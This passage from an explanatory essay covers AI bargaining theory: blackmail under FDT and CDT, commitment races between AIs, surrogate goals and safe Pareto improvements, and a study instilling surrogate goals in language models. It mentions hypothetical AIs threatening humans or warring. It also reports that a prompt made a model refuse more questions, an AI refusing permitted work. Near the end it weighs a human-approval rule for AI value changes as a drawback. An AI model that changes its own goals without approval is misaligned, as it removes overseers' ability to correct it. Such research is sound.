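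It would also avoid a strange result that Schwarz derives from supposing that FDT in general makes different recommendations. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while a CDT agent would stay childless and be happier. Some commenters reply that the story is inconsistent, because the father faced the same choice only if his own existence also depended on what FDT recommends, and the same must hold for each earlier generation. Schwarz answers that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

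Schwarz's last objection is that an agent can deter blackmail without FDT. Someone proud or vengeful enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured such motives, and says that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. A commenter objects that this changes an agent's goals to make up for a defect in how it pursues them. Pride can also make an agent refuse too often. To refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent must value defiance at more than $999,000. It would then also defy a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, even though agents disposed to pay that predictor lose less money on average than those disposed to refuse. However, pride, unlike FDT, requires no theory of impossible suppositions.

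### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent that has decided to refuse threats must still recognise them, or it will turn down ordinary trades as well. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, starts from a default, meaning what would have happened if the other party had made no demand. A blackmailer gives the target two options that are both worse than the default, whereas a trader offers something better. But once the demand has arrived, the default is no longer possible, and the agent cannot infer it from the remaining payoffs. Without a default, leaving someone's car intact looks like charity. Nesov finds no formal definition that solves this. He suspects that people just call a proposal "blackmail" when they intuitively feel they should not cooperate.

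People often disagree about the default. A demand for $1,000 to save a drowning child seems like blackmail to anyone who assumes the passer-by should save the child anyway. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. One commenter proposes that the default is what the other party would do if it thought the target did not respond to incentives. This fits the usual idea that a threatener would have no reason to do the harm if it could not influence the target. But the same commenter notes that an agent could exploit this definition by modifying itself to enjoy hurting people, so that its threats became offers to stop. The target would then have to ask whether the agent would have modified itself if it had not expected people to give in.

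### Commitment races

The argument for refusal also assumes that the blackmailer adjusts her plans to the target. If she has already bound herself to punish every refuser, whatever she predicts, being a refuser does not protect anyone from her. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

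An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because the order that matters is the one in which agents learn about each other. An agent that knows of another's commitment will tend to adapt to it, so each would like to commit before it has worked out what the other will do. This pushes agents to make permanent decisions in ignorance, even if they never meet and know each other only by prediction. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve early on to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution (the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains) as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet, each takes the other for a bully, and they go to war.

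A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents don't need to rush their commitments. An agent must commit before it simulates the others and learns their commitments, and before it has done so much computation that they can no longer simulate it, but that may leave it plenty of time to think. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) is less optimistic. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AIs, agrees that agents can avoid crude mistakes by making their commitments conditional on what they learn later. But he argues that they still have an incentive to limit how much their demands depend on each other's, and can end up making incompatible demands.

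Yudkowsky thinks only agents that behave foolishly would get into these races. Suppose he and another player can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6 instead of $5, even if they commit to it early. For a demand of $9, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/9.

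Against a player who insists on $6 anyway, Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 instead of the $4 he would get by always agreeing. But the rule is less harsh than outright refusal, and it works better when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If the other player sincerely believes that $5.50 is a fair share, the two fail to agree only about 9% of the time. A similar rule would work in Mechanical Blackmail. An agent who refused at random once in a thousand times would wipe out the blackmailer's profit, provided the blackmailer could not foresee which time it would be. Such rare refusals would not deter a threatener that loses little by carrying out its threat.

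The rule gives other players a reason to make fair demands only if they respond to it. DiGiovanni points out that a player who sees that the other will reject high demands has reason to ask for less, but one who sees that the other is committed to a high demand has reason to give in. DiGiovanni sees no strong grounds for expecting advanced AIs to settle on the same way of bargaining, and thinks it risky to insist on fairness with everyone when some may already have committed to demanding more. Yudkowsky says he was describing a property that a solution should have, and does not know how to derive such a solution from first principles. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but advises against training AIs to make fair demands without another safeguard, such as a surrogate goal that would make a failed negotiation less harmful.

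## Surrogate goals: redirecting a threat instead of refusing it

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent in the hope that threateners will target it instead of anything the owner cares about. The idea comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

Extortion matters to the Center because a threat that fails may be carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann imagines an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans care about. Another AI that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate human preferences, such as killing people. If the first AI refuses and the second carries out its threat, the result could be among the worst possible outcomes. Baumann therefore looks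 for a way to make carrying out a threat harmless, even if extortion continues.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Baumann's post later named it. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) presented a more general and rigorous version.

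### How the substitution works

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses and he follows through, she is still alive. The diameter is so specific because such spheres almost never occur otherwise, so Alice can pursue her other goals when nobody is threatening her. Baumann expects the method to be more useful for AI systems than for people, who can't easily choose what to care about.

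Some invented numbers show who gains. Suppose a threatener demands 60 from an AI agent that manages its owner's money. Following through would cost the threatener 10 and the owner 200, and the agent gives in 70% of the time. The owner expects to lose

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102,

and the threatener expects to gain 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39. Now the owner makes the agent care just as much about a harmless event that would also cost the threatener 10 to bring about. If the threatener threatens that event instead, the agent still gives in 70% of the time and the threatener still expects 39. But the owner loses nothing when the agent refuses, so the owner's expected loss falls to 42.

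The owner still pays the 60 as often as before, and Baumann accepts that surrogate goals do nothing to stop this. A policy of refusal might stop it by deterring the threat, in which case the owner would lose nothing and the threatener would miss out on the 39 it had expected. But Baumann worries that threateners would punish agents for adopting such policies, to discourage others, and would aim the punishment at what those agents originally cared about. Some threateners might also have committed themselves before they learned of the refusal. With these numbers, refusing is better than having a surrogate goal only if fewer than 21% of threateners would go ahead anyway, because the owner loses 200 each time one does.

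An agent can also combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing threats. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. When people delegate a negotiation, they often can't tell whether a change would be a Pareto improvement, because they don't know how the negotiation would have gone without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that are Pareto improvements no matter how the negotiation would have gone.

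Let Γ be the original game, with its players, their options and their payoffs u. The players hand it over to representatives, and Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach. The players could instead tell them to play a modified game Γˢ, with fewer options or different payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player.

Here u measures what the original players care about, even if their representatives pursue something else. Nobody has to estimate the probability of any outcome.

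In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a commission, with or without an army, to either demand the desert or yield it. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. But a country without an army gets −5 against one with an army, so both will bring armies.

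The two parliaments can do better by telling their commissions not to use the armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. When they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, because an armed commission could otherwise exploit an unarmed one.

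The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that removing such options changes nothing else. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or the scale of their payoffs. This last assumption is more doubtful, because people often coordinate on whatever stands out, and changing the labels can change what stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as extra information, separate from the game. The assumption would then either not cover these cases or require the players to translate the context along with the options.

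A surrogate goal works like the countries' instructions, except that only the target has to change its goals. The threatener just has to respond to the change. A surrogate goal may not be the target's best option, though, because an SPI is defined only as better than a particular default, here an agent that gives in 70% of the time, and other policies may be better still. DiGiovanni discusses this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), and Oesterheld has called it a gap in the justification for SPIs.

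One response is to find changes that improve any strategy the players might have started with. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), do this with "renegotiation". Each side bargains as planned, but if their plans are incompatible, they switch to a less destructive outcome that both have proposed. For example, two AIs could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

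Two later papers extend the theory. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) ask whether a given set of assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond guarantees that one game will turn out better than another. They prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. But they give an efficient method for assumptions that meet a technical condition, as most natural ones do.

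*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) finds SPIs in many more games by letting players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or trade with outsiders who bet on the result. One example is a game of Chicken in which both drivers get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never choose it. The drivers commit to act on the result of a symbolic version of the game, then play that version first. If only the second driver swerves in the symbolic game, the second driver concedes in the real one and the first hands over 3 of the 8, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements for the other results turn every payoff v into 0.5v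 + 2.5, which is never worse for either driver and preserves the structure of the game.

In randomly generated games, payments between players made SPIs much more common than earlier methods did. With outside bettors, SPIs exist in almost every game where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. However, all the players must make binding agreements before they play, so these arrangements would help a target only if the threatener were willing to sign.

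### Getting the threatener to switch

A surrogate goal protects an agent only if the threatener believes the agent holds it. Observers usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Alice's daily behaviour shows that she wants to avoid death, but a well-designed surrogate goal has no effect on what she does until someone threatens it. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), points out that she could prove her sincerity by spending resources on preventing platinum spheres, but the design was meant to avoid this sort of waste. Baumann would prefer to build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, and to include the surrogate goal from the start. If the threatener still thinks the goal is a ruse, it will threaten what Alice originally cared about, and she will respond as she would have without the surrogate goal.

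Even a threatener that believes in the surrogate goal may not switch. In the numerical example, it expects 39 from either threat, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's remedy is to choose a substitute that reduces the threatener's payoff slightly less when carried out. If the loss were 9 instead of 10, the threatener would expect 39.3 and would switch. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent could instead give in slightly less often to threats of real harm. But a threatener that failed to notice the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals and carry out the real harm more often.

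A small discount is enough only if the target knows the threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows these payoffs. Suppose each payoff varies with a standard deviation of 1, and carrying out the threat against the surrogate goal is better for the threatener by μ on average. If μ is 0, the threatener chooses the surrogate goal only half the time. By Baumann's formulas, this rises to 76% when μ is 1 and 92% when μ is 2. But a larger μ also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. If the threat is fully credible, the target's expected loss in bargaining is about 0.28, 0.60 and 1.03 when μ is 0, 1 and 2. The loss is above zero even when μ is 0 because the threatener benefits from having two threats to choose from.

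The discount may still be worthwhile if the threatened harm is large. In the earlier example, the owner expects to lose 60 from failed negotiations. If the standard deviation were 5 and the owner made the surrogate threat two standard deviations more attractive, the owner would save roughly 55 and lose about 5 in bargaining.

Some threats have no obvious harmless equivalent. A threat against one company may draw in a third party who would not care if the threatener burned money instead. The target may also be able to fight back, such as by answering a smear campaign with its own advertising, and it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. Baumann adds that if Alice's relatives all adopted different surrogate goals, Bob might still prefer to threaten her life, because that would pressure the whole family at once. Ideally, agents with similar goals would choose similar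 surrogates, but they would have to coordinate to do so.

An owner who no longer fears that threats will be carried out may also be tempted to bargain harder. DiGiovanni expects other parties to go along with an SPI only if it doesn't lead to higher demands against them. This is a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent making the demands still fears the threats it will face. AI developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's example is a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the surrogate goal.

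### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could get language models to treat a substitute threat like an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. By default, some models never gave in to threats, and some gave in to completely pointless ones about as often as to ordinary ones. Either tendency would have made the comparison nearly meaningless, so the researchers wrote their prompts to correct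 for both.

They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to money-burning threats as models had responded to the matching ordinary threats.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that responded had no way of knowing that the threatened harm was harmless.
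- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was far worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable three-step results.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as when a bush fire approaches a house full of cash. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the models' behaviour in these scenarios. The three-step method changed it by about 1–5% and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by slightly over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it did not. The simple prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused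 more questions. The researchers favour the three-step method because it did nearly as well as fine-tuning on threats and had fewer side effects.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might follow a simple prompt much better. A bigger limitation is that the threats were written in advance, so no real adversary had to decide whether to burn money or spread rumours. The results show that a model can respond to both threats in nearly the same way, which a surrogate goal needs, but they do not show that a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

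### Threats from a distance

Most of this work concerns AI agents that interact with each other, so applying it to acausal threats takes some guesswork. A distant threatener could learn of a surrogate goal only by predicting the agent. Baumann suggests that a threatener could run a faithful simulation of an agent to check that it had really changed its goals. Credibility therefore seems to be less of a problem if the threatener can model its target in detail. To predict how the target would respond to a threat, the threatener would have to work out what the target cared about, which would reveal the surrogate goal.

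A cruder predictor would be more dangerous. If it knew only that most agents hate torture, it would never guess that its target also hated platinum spheres, and the target could not tell it. A surrogate goal that many agents shared might be easier to guess. But agents that cannot communicate would have to settle on a goal that stood out to all of them, which is difficult when the goal is supposed to be arbitrary.

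The agent might not keep the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky objected that once it cared about spheres, it would have the same reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also be made to care about keeping its goals as they are. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that chooses whole policies, would not need to change its goals. It could adopt a policy of acting as if spheres mattered whenever someone threatened to make one. This would suit the acausal case, where the threatener already responds to a predicted policy.

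Such an agent might prefer a policy of refusal, for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give, but a surrogate goal could still protect it from a predictor's mistakes. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser is ruined whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. If the blackmailer had found it slightly cheaper to threaten a surrogate goal, the same mistake would have harmed nothing she originally cared about. Schwarz's objection that a committed refuser may end up ruined to save $1 would then be much weaker. This would work only if the blackmailer was right about her surrogate goal despite being wrong about whether she would pay.
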